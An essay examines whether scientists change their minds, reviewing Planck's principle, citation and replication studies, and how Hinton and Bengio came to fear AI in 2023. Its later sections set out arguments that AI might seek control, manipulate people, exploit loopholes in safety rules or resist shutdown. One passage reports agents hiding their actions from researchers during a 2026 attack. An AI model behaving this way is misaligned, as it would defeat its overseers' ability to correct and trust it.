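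*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* suggests that outsiders simply stayed away while the star was alive. A scientist considering a move into a new subject has to guess how people in the field will receive the work, and a dominant scientist with settled views makes the move look less worthwhile. In Undark's *Do the Deaths of Top Scientists Make Way for New Growth?* (2019), the physicist Aaron Clauset says that many people in a field have a stake in the success of a star's ideas, so the star doesn't have to exert power personally. The philosopher of science Kevin Zollman adds that scientists usually have more ideas than time, so they don't need much discouragement to pick a different one.

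If this is right, more people should enter a subfield after the death of a more eminent scientist. To test this, the authors split the subfields at the median of each of several measures and estimated the effect separately for each half. The last six rows of the table cover only subfields whose stars were in the more cited half.

| Measure used to split the subfields | Change in non-collaborators' papers, low side | High side |
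|---|---|---|
| Star's citations | +4% | +13% |
| Star's NIH funding | +1% | +18% |
| Star's number of papers | +6% | +12% |
| Star's share of the subfield's papers | +7% | +13% |
| Similarity of the subfield's articles | +22% | +7% |
| How much the subfield cites itself | +17% | +10% |
| How much its authors work in closed circles | +14% | +7% |
| Editorials written by the star's collaborators | +16% | +9% |
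| Collaborators on NIH grant panels | +14% | −8% |
| Collaborators' share of the subfield's NIH funding | +19% | +9% |

All four measures of eminence fit the deterrence explanation, but by a rough calculation from the published standard errors, only the difference for funding is clearly larger than chance would produce. A result in the appendix also doesn't fit. For stars who belonged to the national academies or held Howard Hughes Medical Institute posts, whom the authors call the "elite of the elite", the rise was only about 3% and statistically indistinguishable from zero. That estimate is imprecise, but if deterrence were the explanation, these stars' deaths should have made the most difference.

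The stars' ages also weaken the study's support for Planck. Non-collaborators' papers rose by about 11% when the star died before 61, but by about 1% when the star was older. If Planck was right, the deaths of older stars should matter most. Perhaps the older stars no longer dominated their subfields.

After a star's death, fewer outsiders entered subfields that were close-knit or where the star's collaborators had more influence over journals and funding. This suggests that a star's circle can continue to discourage outsiders or actively keep them out. But these are correlations, since stars weren't randomly assigned well-placed collaborators, and the differences between close-knit and looser subfields are not statistically significant. Among less cited stars, the pattern mostly disappears, and on two measures it reverses.

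*The Social Abduction of Science* (2021) overstates its findings when it reports that the influx "did not occur" where the star's circle kept its editorial influence or its control over funding. Where collaborators wrote many editorials, the estimated rise was smaller but still about 9%. Only the estimate for grant panels is negative, and it has a wide margin of error and comes from about 9% of the subfields in that comparison.

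### Publishing less is not changing one's mind

The study measured papers, grants and citations, but it did not record what scientists believed or whether they accepted or rejected an idea. An outsider who entered a subfield in 1995 may have already held the same opinions for twenty years and only then decided they were worth publishing there.

The collaborators may not have changed their minds either. According to Inside Higher Ed, Azoulay found in a 2010 paper that close collaborators' productivity fell by 5% to 8% after a star's death. In a separate study, the fall within the star's own subfields was 20.7%. The studies used different samples, but the gap suggests that many collaborators moved to other subjects. They could have moved because they had lost a partner, a laboratory or a source of money, while still thinking the star had been right.

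This is mostly evidence that a subfield's literature took a new direction because different people were writing it. Someone who read only the journals could easily have thought that the experts had changed their minds.

*Innovation by Displacement* (2025) nevertheless describes the study as empirically confirming Planck's claim. Azoulay and his co-authors are more careful. In the abstract of their 2015 draft, they answer the title's question with "Sort of." In the published article, they say their results "lend credence" to Planck's remark, but suggest that established scientists may have too much to lose by resisting a scientific revolution and more influence over everyday research. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025), a study of the deep learning revolution, interprets their work better. It says that inertia often comes from the position and influence of the people in charge,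 and that age alone does not explain it.

The paper also leaves open whether the deterrence does harm. A dominant figure may help a young field settle on shared methods, and the prospect of leading a field may encourage people to take risks early in their careers.

### What carries over to AI

When some AI researchers became alarmed in 2023, the leaders of their field were still alive, and two of those leaders became alarmed too. The study compares subfields that have a star with subfields that have lost one. It includes no cases in which a living star changed their mind, so it can't be used to estimate how many colleagues would follow.

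"Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?" also warns against applying its results outside the life sciences, since insiders would probably have the advantage where research depends on expensive, specialised equipment. The most advanced AI research does, because it needs enormous computing power. Writing about the dangers of AI needs much less, so outsiders could join that discussion more easily than they could build a leading model.

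Deterrence still seems worth taking seriously. A researcher who worried privately about AI in 2015 might have worked on something else because the field's most eminent figures showed little interest in the question. The shortage of papers would then have been poor evidence of how many people were worried. Since 2023, deterrence could also have kept some doubters out of the debate, because a colleague who finds Hinton's warnings unconvincing may prefer not to contradict him in public.

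## What citations show about changed minds

Messeri could date a geologist's acceptance that continents move only from work that editors had agreed to print, and Azoulay and his co-authors counted papers without asking what anybody thought. Citations look more promising. Most papers cite many earlier ones, and the surrounding text often shows what the author thinks of them. If a psychologist builds on a finding in 2010, disputes it in 2016 and never mentions it again, the citations seem to record a change of mind without the need for an interview.

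Citations show a change of mind only if authors cite the work they rely on and stop citing it when they stop believing it. But authors also cite papers to attack them, to satisfy a referee, or out of habit, copying standard references from their last paper. Someone who has stopped believing a claim may also move to another subject.

Departures of this kind can be misleading. Suppose 100 researchers publish on an effect every year and all of them cite it favourably. Then 40 stop believing in it and take up other subjects. The yearly count falls from 100 to 60, but all the remaining citations are favourable, so anyone who judges the field by the tone of its citations will conclude that nobody changed their mind. If 40 newcomers who believe in the effect replace the people who left, the count also returns to 100.

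### Economic historians who took up statistics

Arthur Diamond, who co-wrote the study of Darwin's reception, also tested Planck's principle on cliometrics, the statistical study of economic history. In *Age and the Acceptance of Cliometrics* (1980), he classed each of 117 people as a cliometrician or not and measured how well year of birth predicted the classification. The relationship was statistically significant, but year of birth explained less than 10% of the variation in acceptance. The result was about the same in the Darwin study.

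The measure records whether a scholar accepted cliometrics but not when, so it can't show who changed their mind. A 30-year-old cliometrician in 1980 may have learned the method as a student and never held another opinion of it, while a 60-year-old had probably trained in something else and switched. Both count as acceptance. Diamond quotes another version of Planck's claim, that "it rarely happens that Saul becomes Paul", and testing it requires knowing what each scholar originally believed.

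Diamond also tried the test on marginal utility theory, the idea that a good's value depends on the benefit of having one more unit of it. He took his sample from an existing list of economists who had accepted the theory, but considered the test of questionable value, partly because he couldn't determine the year each of them accepted it. The people on the list were also between 4 and 34 years old when the theory appeared in 1871, so the list can't show how older economists reacted, and its youngest members were too young to have held an earlier view.

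### Does the literature still split into camps?

Sociologists Uri Shwed and Peter Bearman studied scientific disputes without labelling individuals. In *The temporal structure of scientific consensus formation* (2010), they examined who cites whom across a whole literature to see whether it still divides into camps. They reasoned that papers mostly cite their own side during a dispute, and that these divisions matter less to the structure of the citation network as the dispute ends.

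The usual measure of such divisions is modularity. For any grouping of the papers, it is the share of citations that link papers in the same group, minus the share expected if the same papers had cited each other at random. A program looks for the grouping with the highest modularity.

In a hypothetical debate over whether a chemical causes cancer, ten papers, five on each side, have 20 citations among them. If the sides cite equally often, chance would put half the citations within a side. Instead, 18 of the 20 are, so modularity is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. A decade later, ten new papers have 20 citations among them, and the best division the program can find puts only 11 of those within a group. Modularity has fallen to 0.05, which Shwed and Bearman would interpret as a sign that the field has reached a consensus.

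The method doesn't need an expert to judge which papers are right, or even to say what they are about. According to a project summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, the researchers first tried it on six questions that are now settled, including whether smoking and coffee cause cancer (only smoking does). They then applied it to claims that were still publicly disputed, such as a link between mobile phones and cancer or between the MMR vaccine and autism.

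Shwed and Bearman found that literatures reach agreement, or fail to, in different ways. *Symmetry Is Beautiful* summarises these patterns. Climate research followed a spiral, in which recent answers quickly raised new questions. Smoking research in the 1950s returned to old questions in cycles. Research on autism and vaccines stayed flat, because scientists were answering irrelevant criticism from outside the field. The autism case shows that a controversy in the newspapers need not reflect a split among researchers.

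*Symmetry Is Beautiful* was a reply to *Detecting Communities through Network Data* (2012), in which the sociologists Bruggeman, Traag and Uitermark objected that Shwed and Bearman had treated every citation as a positive tie and a lack of citations as disagreement. This is a serious problem. If the nine citations between groups in the second decade of the cancer example were all rebuttals, modularity would still be 0.05, though the two sides would be arguing more than ever. Conversely, two teams that agree about everything but study different organs, and so have no reason to cite each other, will look like hostile camps.

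Even when the measure is accurate for a field, it provides little information about the people in it. Modularity would fall if one camp adopted the other's view, but also if the losing camp retired and nobody replaced it, which is what Planck expected.

### What psychologists believe after a failed replication

To find out how well citations track belief, we need a case in which researchers measured both, and psychology has come closest to providing one. Since about 2014, large teams have repeated well-known psychology experiments with far more participants and failed to reproduce many of the original results.

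McDiarmid, Tullett and colleagues tracked psychologists' beliefs before and after four of these replication projects in *Psychologists update their beliefs about effect sizes after replication studies* (2021). According to a thesis from the same project, *Psychologists Substantially (But Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs After Replication Evidence* (2021), 1,096 psychologists read summaries of studies due for replication. For each study, they estimated the size of the effect and the probability that it was larger than a tenth of a standard deviation, the thesis's threshold for a non-trivial effect. They answered again after seeing the results.

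The researchers compared the answers with a Bayesian model of how far each person should have moved, given where they started and how strong the new evidence was. Suppose a psychologist thinks there is a 70% chance that an effect is real, which is odds of 7 to 3. A large replication then finds nothing, and that result is 20 times as probable if the effect isn't real. The odds should become 7 to 60, or about 10%. If the psychologist says 40% instead, they have moved a long way in the right direction but treated the result as only 3.5 times as probable if the effect isn't real.

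The psychologists in the study changed their minds about as much as they had predicted, but less than the model implied they should if they trusted the results. They under-reacted both when their confidence should have risen and when it should have fallen, so loyalty to the original findings doesn't seem to explain it. McDiarmid and her co-authors also found no evidence that psychologists were more critical of a replication when that would have protected their existing beliefs, or that those with a personal stake changed their minds less.

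That is quite encouraging for anyone who thinks evidence changes scientists' minds. But these psychologists had agreed to read the evidence and knew somebody was watching how they reacted. Their answers also had no consequences for them. It might be much harder to give up a claim in print after building a research programme on it.

### What psychologists go on citing

In *Citation Patterns Following a Strongly Contradictory Replication Result*, Hardwicke, Szűcs and colleagues (2021) examined how psychologists cited studies after replications strongly contradicted them. They chose cases where the replication was much stronger evidence than the original study.

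| Claim | People in original study | People in replication | Original effect | Effect in replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using self-control on one task leaves less for the next (1998 study) | 67 | 2,141 | 2.05 | 0.04 |
| The same, in a computer-based version (2014 study) | 26 | 2,141 | 0.68 | 0.04 |
| Facial expressions affect how people feel | 92 | 2,124 | 0.82 | 0.03 |
| Exposure to money increases support for free markets | 30 | 6,333 | 0.80 | 0.01 |
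| Seeing the American flag shifts people towards the Republicans | 70 | 4,896 | 0.50 | 0.01 |

The effects are in standard deviations, except those for facial expressions, which are differences between average ratings. The two self-control studies share one replication, which was meant to test the 1998 study but used a modified version of the 2014 task.

The team then read 604 articles that cited the original studies, from the year before each replication and the years after it, and judged whether each citation was favourable. For the study of facial expressions, favourable citations fell from 88% to 78%, and unfavourable ones rose from none to 7%. For the 1998 study of self-control, the favourable share barely changed, from 79% to 77%. That study was cited 191 times in 2015, the year before the replication, and 199 times in 2019.

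Most articles that cited the 1998 study didn't mention the replication. Only 20% did in 2017 and 18% in 2019. But over 88% of articles that cited the 2014 version mentioned it. The 1998 study had nearly 2,000 citations by the end of 2019, and the 2014 study had 36. The people citing the 2014 study were probably specialists who followed the dispute, while many of those citing the 1998 study probably just needed a reference for a familiar idea. If so, much of the 1998 study's citation record reflects habit and is weak evidence of what anyone concluded from the replication.

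Some authors had considered the replication and disagreed with it. Of the 60 articles that mentioned it and still cited the original favourably, 31 gave a reason, usually that the replication had used different methods or that the effect appears only under certain conditions. Few defences came from the original authors or their collaborators. Of the 45 articles across all the cases that defended an original study, one of that study's authors helped write three, and a past collaborator of its first author helped write nine.

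Hardwicke and his co-authors examined only four sets of experiments, which they picked because they were prominent. Larger samples show a similar pattern, with one partial exception. In *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?*, von Hippel (2022) followed 98 articles from 2008 that other researchers had tried to replicate by 2015. A failed replication reduced an article's citations by 5% to 9% compared with a successful one, but this reduction was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Fewer than 3% of the articles that cited the original also cited the replication attempt. *The Effect of Replications on Citation Patterns*, which covers 95 replications from one large project, reports little evidence that citations adjusted to the results.

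*Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (2023) is the exception. It used a larger sample of 228 papers that had failed to replicate, and estimated that their citations fell by 14% on average, with the decline growing over time. This doesn't really contradict von Hippel, whose estimate was too imprecise to rule out a moderate fall, but it suggests that citations do respond slowly. Even so, a 14% decline is small given new evidence that the finding may not exist.

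### Why a citation is a poor date for a conversion

Psychologists who saw the replications changed their minds substantially, while papers went on citing the original studies much as before. The studies of beliefs and the studies of citations followed different people, so we can't say that any particular psychologist stopped believing in an effect and kept citing it. Many citing authors had probably never heard of the replication. Others may have learned of it when their own study was half finished. Hardwicke and colleagues also raise the possibility that researchers who think a replication has refuted an effect see no future in the topic and leave it, so the effect's defenders write the papers that follow.

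Citations therefore tend to lag behind changes in belief by an unknown amount. Psychologists had lost confidence in the 1998 self-control study by 2019, but its yearly citations didn't show it. If an author explicitly rejects a claim they once defended, they had changed their mind by the date of the paper, and perhaps years earlier. A favourable citation is weaker evidence that they still believe the claim, and a missing citation is almost no evidence either way.

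Citations are better at showing which ideas a field is using. Even there, it matters a lot which publications one counts.

### The two camps in AI's own history

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun were on the winning side of an earlier, long conflict in AI between the symbolic and connectionist camps. The symbolic camp wanted to program machines with explicit rules for reasoning about symbols, while the connectionist camp wanted networks of simple artificial neurons to learn from examples. *Neurons Spike Back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) traces the conflict through the publications indexed in Web of Science, a large database of scientific papers.

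For one figure, they searched for terms typical of each camp, such as "expert system" or "perceptron", and compared how many cited publications each search produced over time. Connectionist work led in the 1940s and 1950s. Symbolic work dominated from the mid-1960s until the early 1990s. By the mid-1990s, connectionist work was clearly ahead again.

This chart is a very poor guide to when AI researchers came to accept neural networks. In the 2000s, machine learning specialists still thought neural networks were archaic and preferred rival methods with firmer mathematical guarantees. The shock in computer vision came in October 2012, more than fifteen years after the chart shows the neural network camp winning. Hinton's team entered an image recognition contest and got the error rate down to about 17%, while the next best entries were at about 27%. One researcher whom Cardon and his co-authors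 interviewed recalled leading figures in the field protesting that this wasn't possible.

The likely reason is the search terms, which Cardon and colleagues publish in full. The connectionist search picked up papers that mention an "artificial neural network" in any field the database covers. An engineer who used a small network to predict the strength of concrete would count, even if they had never taken a side in a dispute about how to build intelligent machines. The chart shows where people were using neural networks, and their use was widespread well before most AI researchers thought neural networks were the future of the field.

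Money also affected what got published. Between 1964 and 1974, a small group at MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford received 75% of the AI research funding from ARPA, the US defence research agency, and the Air Force, and this group favoured the symbolic approach. Some of the symbolic camp's dominance in the literature was therefore bought, and tells us less than it seems to about what researchers would have concluded if both camps had had the same computers. (Frank Rosenblatt, the leading connectionist of the period, died in 1971. Outsiders didn't move in afterwards, as they did in biomedicine. The field abandoned neural networks and funders cut off the money.)

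For a second figure, Cardon and his co-authors took 27,656 publications that mention artificial intelligence and mapped the 100 authors those publications cited most, linking authors who often appear in the same reference lists. The map divides clearly into a connectionist half, with Hinton and LeCun at its centre, and a symbolic half, which includes Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy, who helped found AI as a field. The symbolic half also includes Hubert Dreyfus and John Searle, philosophers famous for attacking symbolic AI, because papers that discuss the symbolic approach also cite its opponents. Shwed and Bearman's critics had complained about this same weakness.

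The map also gives each author a single position based on publications from many decades, so it can't show anyone changing sides. Minsky built a neural network machine as a student in 1951, and in 1969 he co-wrote the book that did most to discredit the approach. The map shows him only in the symbolic camp.

Hinton and LeCun are another reason to read the map cautiously. They are close together on it because of decades of shared technical work, and no measure based on those citations could have predicted their disagreement about existential risk.

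### AI safety and AI ethics as separate communities

Co-authorship might be a better measure than citations for studying how opinions spread. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) examined co-authorship in AI safety, which they associate with technical robustness and long-term existential risk, and AI ethics, which concentrates on harms such as discrimination. They chose co-authorship over citations, which they considered a noisy signal of how other researchers receive an idea.

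They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, filtered them with keyword lists and a language model, and kept 6,442. They then classed each author as safety, ethics or mixed by the vocabulary of their papers. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community. Someone in AI ethics who became worried about extinction, or a safety researcher who began to doubt that risk, would therefore have few co-authors who already agreed with their new view.

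The separation is real, but parts of the study exaggerate it. Of the authors with at least two papers, 51% counted as mixed, which is a lot for two fields divided by a "schism". Roytburg and Miller also stress that the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between the communities. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 53%, so nearly all of this concentration comes from the shape of the network rather than from a divide. Chains of at most five collaborations connected 16.9% of safety-ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when the labels were random, which is better evidence of separation.

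The result also depends on who counts as a safety researcher. In *Whose Safety?* (2026), a study of whether AI safety research neglects racism, Silva and Oduro used a narrower definition of safety, centred on misuse and loss of control of highly capable systems. Of the 1,882 papers in their collection that Roytburg and Miller had classified as safety, only 27.3% met this definition. The rest were mostly about ordinary reliability or general machine learning. For ethics papers, the two classifications matched 81% of the time. So the gap that Roytburg and Miller measured is mainly between people who study fairness and people who study robustness in a broad sense, and many in the second group may have no particular opinion about extinction.

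Silva and Oduro's figures show safety research growing from 0.5% of accepted papers at ten conferences in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. The conferences also nearly tripled in size, so the number of safety papers rose from roughly 35 to nearly 1,300. This growth doesn't necessarily mean the field became alarmed, because much of it was in work on attacking and defending language models, which companies need to sell a chatbot, whatever they think about existential risk. Together, robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling rose from 18% of safety papers to 60%. The counts also don't show whether the researchers had switched from other subjects or had only just started publishing.

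None of these studies of AI research measures whether any individual changed their mind about existential risk. To do that with citations, someone would have to pick researchers who were already publishing before ChatGPT, find what they had cited on the subject, read each citing passage to see whether they agreed with the cited work, and follow the same people for years. Most researchers would probably be excluded at the start, because someone who works on computer vision has no reason to cite anything about extinction. Hinton gave his warnings mainly in interviews, which have no reference lists.

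## Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who became worried in 2023

The evidence about Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio comes from interviews, talks and essays, because neither announced a change of mind in a scientific paper. Most of these sources have dates, so we can compare what each man later remembered with what he said at the time.

### Hinton before and after March 2023

Hinton knew the argument for worrying long before he became worried. In November 2015 the New Yorker quoted him as saying that less intelligent things don't have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones. He also thought governments would use advanced AI to terrorise people, but he didn't expect it before 2070. By January 2017 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how advanced AI could go wrong, was using his name to show that the subject was respectable. A critic had complained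 that people who worry about superintelligence look like cranks, and MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) lists ten reputable researchers in reply, including Hinton.

On 25 March 2023, CBS published an interview in which Hinton said he had until recently expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years. He now thought it might take 20 or less, and no longer completely ruled out five. The interviewer asked whether he shared the concern that a system so much smarter than people could be massively dangerous. "I do a bit," he said, and then talked about what Vladimir Putin might do with autonomous weapons. He would say only that AI wiping out humanity was "not inconceivable". *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote*, a transcript with comments, suggests that he seemed more concerned about misuse than about well-meaning people accidentally losing control.

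Six weeks later, just after leaving Google, he told MIT Technology Review that he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether these systems would become more intelligent than people, according to Fortune (2023). In The Spectator Australia's *‘We may be history’* (2023), he said that he had "always kind of ignored" the threat of extinction but now thought there was a significant chance of it. When the interviewer pressed him for a number, he said that someone who understands so little about two alternatives should say 50%. He was expressing ignorance with that figure, so it doesn't show that his estimate jumped from near zero to 50% in a few weeks.

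"Ignored" is probably the right word, because Hinton already found the argument about control plausible in 2015 but thought the danger was too far away to matter. The biggest change by 2023 was in how soon he expected very capable AI to arrive.

He gave three reasons for this in an interview PBS broadcast on 9 May 2023, *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of the “Existential Threat” of AI*. First, a year or two earlier he had found that PaLM, a large language model at Google, could explain why his jokes were funny, his private test of whether such systems understood anything. Second, he said that ChatGPT had thousands of times more knowledge than any person, with perhaps a hundredth as many connections as a human brain. Third, a couple of months before the interview, he had become convinced that the brain's way of learning was worse than that of digital systems.

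### Why identical copies alarmed him

Hinton's third reason came out of his work on an alternative to digital computers, which use a lot of energy because every chip must follow its instructions exactly. He wanted much cheaper hardware that computes with continuously varying analog signals and lets a network learn to exploit the quirks of its own chip. In December 2022 he proposed a learning method, the forward-forward algorithm, that might suit such machines. A LessWrong forum user called "the gears to ascension" described them as chunks of trained matter that depend on the defects of one piece of hardware.

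But nobody can copy what such a machine has learned. "When that hardware dies, so does the learned knowledge," according to Noema, and a new machine has to learn slowly from the old one, as a student learns from a teacher. Hinton calls this kind of computation mortal. Digital hardware is expensive, but it lets engineers run exactly the same model on different machines, "which makes the model immortal", as Hinton (2023) writes in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, the abstract of a talk at MIT. He had already presented the comparison in Cambridge on 25 May 2023, in a lecture titled "Two Paths to Intelligence" (CSER, *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture*, 2023).

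Copying also lets a system learn faster. Suppose engineers run 10,000 identical copies of a network and give each one different pages to read. Each copy works out how its connection strengths should change to predict its own pages better. The computers average those changes and apply the average to every copy, so the copies stay identical and each benefits from what the others read. People can't share what they learn this way. Bengio, who took up the argument in his August 2023 essay, puts spoken language at 39 bits per second. A model with a trillion connection strengths of 16 bits each contains 16 trillion bits, which would take about 13,000 years to pass on at that rate.

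This is a good argument that digital systems can accumulate far more knowledge than any person. But it doesn't show that they have a better learning algorithm, which is the stronger claim Hinton made on PBS. A teenager has heard about 100 million words, and Google trained PaLM on 780 billion words and pieces of words, several thousand times as many. If a model knows thousands of times more after reading thousands of times more, it may learn no more from each page than a person does, and possibly less. Hinton could reply that this doesn't matter in practice as long as there is enough to read. His comparison of connections is harder to assess, because a brain also uses its connections to see, move and keep a body alive.

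Hinton also made sharing sound more immediate than it was. Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* quotes him as saying at a conference in May 2023, "Whenever one [model] learns anything, all the others know it." That is true during training. But companies normally stopped adjusting a chatbot's connection strengths after releasing it, so what one copy learned in a conversation did not reach the others.

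Hinton already knew before 2023 that digital copies of a network can share knowledge. Engineers had been copying networks and pooling their learning across many machines for at least a decade, and much of that work happened at Google while he was there. PaLM and ChatGPT were new, and they seem to have convinced him that a familiar technical convenience could make machines more intelligent than people. The argument about shared learning explained what he had seen, but it would probably not have alarmed him in 2015, when the systems that could share their learning were much less capable.

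### The step from capable to uncontrollable

None of this implies that more intelligent machines would take over. A library can also be copied and contains more knowledge than any person, but people don't worry about losing control to it. Hinton therefore also needed an argument about the machines' goals.

In Hinton's version of the argument, people will let AI systems set their own subgoals because that makes the systems more efficient. Getting more control helps with almost any goal, so a capable system will tend to choose it as a subgoal. He compares this with a baby in a high chair who keeps dropping a spoon so that its mother will pick it up. A system much smarter than people would also be good at manipulating them, so it wouldn't need robots or weapons of its own. He also argued from evolution that if several such systems existed, the one that made the most copies of itself would displace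 the others, and being kind to humans might not help it do so.

Bengio gave a more exact version of the argument about goals in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* in July 2024. He considers a system with a main goal and a safety rule written in ordinary language. If the system can't easily achieve the goal without breaking the rule, it has to search for a way to satisfy both, and it is likely to find an interpretation that respects the letter of the rule but not its purpose. Companies already employ lawyers to find such interpretations of the law. A legislature can close a loophole after somebody has used it, but Bengio doubts that people would get many chances to correct a superintelligent system.

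The argument about rules is quite strong on why such systems might misbehave, but weaker on how that would lead to a catastrophe. A sales program could exploit a loophole in its honesty policy without trying to take control of anything. To conclude that people would permanently lose control, we also have to assume that the system has goals broad enough to make power useful, that it can act in the world over long periods, and that people can't correct it once they notice the problem. LeCun thinks designers can avoid some of these conditions, and this is the main point of dispute with him.

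Hinton has described how greater intelligence might make AI safer. In September 2026, Ma reports, he imagined an AI told to reduce carbon dioxide. A moderately intelligent system might conclude that it should get rid of people, but a really smart one would realise that the people who set the task wanted a better world to live in. Understanding what people want is different from caring about it, though, and Hinton thinks current systems mainly care about achieving whatever goal they are given. He pointed to the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents worked together and hid their actions from researchers. But the agents had been instructed to find ways to exploit a software flaw, so the attack doesn't show that a system with a harmless task would behave that way.

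### What Bengio had known since 2019

Bengio's case is better documented because he wrote about it at length soon afterwards. In an August 2023 essay, he recalls reading an early version of *Human Compatible*, the 2019 book in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that people could lose control of AI whose goals don't match their own. Bengio understood the argument "intellectually", but he still thought AI research was doing more good than harm, and he continued his own work while "looking the other way".

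Bengio set the argument aside because human-level AI seemed very distant and because he assumed it would work so differently from existing systems that nobody could design safety measures for it yet. He was glad that some people studied AI safety, but he kept trying to give neural networks the slow, deliberate reasoning that psychologists call "system 2".

Bengio says his view of ChatGPT changed gradually. At first he looked for failures and found many, which seemed to confirm that machines were still far from deliberate reasoning. Over the next month or two he grew more impressed. Then GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, showed clear progress on the abilities he thought were missing, although its makers had probably changed little except the computing power and data. Several researchers, including Bengio, had argued in print that such progress would require new ingredients. He had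 also spent two years on a method that might supply them, so he had reason to think the remaining gap was small. TIME describes his reaction to ChatGPT as "visceral" and says he needed all winter and much of the spring to adjust.

Bengio's change of mind is close to what Bayes' rule requires. Larger models did better than his earlier view implied they could, and he changed his estimate. He was unusually well placed to notice, because it would be hard for him to overlook the failure of an argument he had published himself.

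He changed his mind about the danger as well as the timing. Once the problem seemed urgent, he read more of the safety literature and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable. He could have learned this in 2019 from Russell's book, which was almost entirely about that problem. He seems to have needed the demonstration before he took the argument seriously enough to check whether anyone had a solution, so it is difficult to credit his change of mind to either one alone.

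Bengio mentions personal motives in all his accounts, but their role varies. In August 2023 he described the technical reasons first, then wrote about his 20-month-old grandchild, who was very present in his thoughts. In a later talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he says that he didn't take the safety arguments seriously until he imagined that his children and grandchild might not have a life in 10 or 20 years, and that "love, not fear" made him change course. These accounts are compatible if the evidence changed his estimate of the risk and thinking about his family led him to act on it. But the later version is simpler and more moving, as stories often become when retold, so the 2023 essay is the better guide to the order of events.

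Press reports of how the two men felt are less reliable than their own accounts. In a May 2023 headline, the BBC reported that Bengio felt "lost" over his life's work, but he denies ever having said this. Hinton's statements about regret differed between interviews that month. The New York Times reported that he regretted his life's work, according to Fortune (2023), but he told The Spectator Australia that he didn't really have regrets and that the decision to work on AI had been wise at the time.

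### Was he looking for reasons to worry?

Bengio says his explanation of why researchers accept reassuring arguments also applies to his own views before 2023, and he acknowledges that biases probably still affect him. He wrote in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* in 2023 that he "would really like to be convinced that we need not worry".

If that is true, he changed his mind against his own wishes, which counts in favour of the evidence. However, a researcher can also have motives for warning of catastrophe, since it may give them a new purpose and gets them a great deal of attention. By 2024 Bengio was chairing an international scientific report on AI safety with more than 70 experts and a panel from 30 countries, the EU and the UN. Nothing suggests that he wanted this in the winter of 2022, but it would now make returning to his old view harder. Neither his motives nor his critics' show whether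 he is right.

His July 2024 essay therefore addresses the arguments themselves. Some people say that AI systems merely predict the next word or will never be conscious. Bengio replies that a system's capabilities are what matter, and that an unconscious machine could still be dangerous. Others accept that AI could reach human level but doubt that this would lead to anything much smarter. He answers that a trained model could run as hundreds of thousands of copies, so one as good as the best human AI researchers would immediately multiply the research workforce. To those who expect AI to be kind, he says that a system that must stay running to achieve its goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off.

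Most of these replies show that the reassuring arguments are inconclusive, but they do much less to show how likely a catastrophe is, and Bengio doesn't claim otherwise. His case depends on who bears the burden of proof. When the worst outcome is extinction, he wants very strong evidence before anyone concludes there is nothing to worry about. A critic could accept everything he says about loopholes and still reject that standard, because almost no powerful technology could meet it in advance.

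In the essay, Bengio also answers the objection that worrying about AI resembles Pascal's wager, in which an infinite stake justifies acting on any probability, however small. He points out that the median AI researcher in a recent survey put the chance of an extinction-level outcome at 5%, which is not tiny. This is a fair reply, but he and Hinton had spent much of 2023 warning the same profession. To the extent that they influenced the answers, the survey is not fully independent evidence for his view.

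### The two open letters of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risks, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. The letter had more than 27,000 signatures in May. Bengio signed it. Hinton did not, because he thought a pause was "completely unrealistic", though he told PBS that the letter might have been a sensible way to get media attention. He wanted companies to spend as much on controlling AI as on developing it, and estimated that they were spending about 99 times as much on development.

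The second letter, in May 2023, was a single sentence calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be made "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war" (quoted in Obsolete). Hinton and Bengio were the lead signatories, followed by the heads of OpenAI and other leading AI companies, which were criticized in the March letter for being in an out-of-control race.

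Hinton was already alarmed when he declined to sign the March letter, so a missing signature was poor evidence that somebody was unconcerned. It is just as easy to make the reverse mistake and assume that everyone who signed was worried. For *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), two MIT students asked early signatories why they had signed. They sent 143 emails, mostly to the first hundred signatories with public addresses and to early signatories at MIT, received 37 contributions, and interviewed 21 people.

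Almost none of these signatories had much hope that the letter would lead to a six-month pause, and a large majority did not expect the apocalyptic scenario described in parts of it. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line", and one anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter. But they shared a belief that AI companies were moving too fast, and they signed to get the attention of regulators and the public, or to give companies an excuse to be cautious. Their specific worries included misinformation, lost jobs and the concentration of power.

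This was a small project for a university course, about three-quarters of the people contacted did not contribute, and those who did may not be typical of the other 50,000. But even a handful of respected experts who signed a letter while rejecting most of it would show that signing does not always mean agreeing. The May letter is probably better evidence because it made only one claim, so nobody could have signed it for the sake of another. It still doesn't show whether a signatory thought the risk was 1% or 50%, or whether they had changed their mind or held the same view for years.

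### Which explanations survive

Demonstrations clearly helped change Hinton's and Bengio's minds, but as part of an accumulation of reasons over months. The single demonstration most likely to have converted Hinton was PaLM's explanation of a joke, which he says shocked him. But Google announced PaLM in April 2022, and eight months later he was still promoting analog hardware. In March 2023 he sounded only mildly concerned. He fully changed his mind only after further evidence from ChatGPT and a theory of why digital systems might be better. Bengio first responded to ChatGPT by looking for its mistakes.

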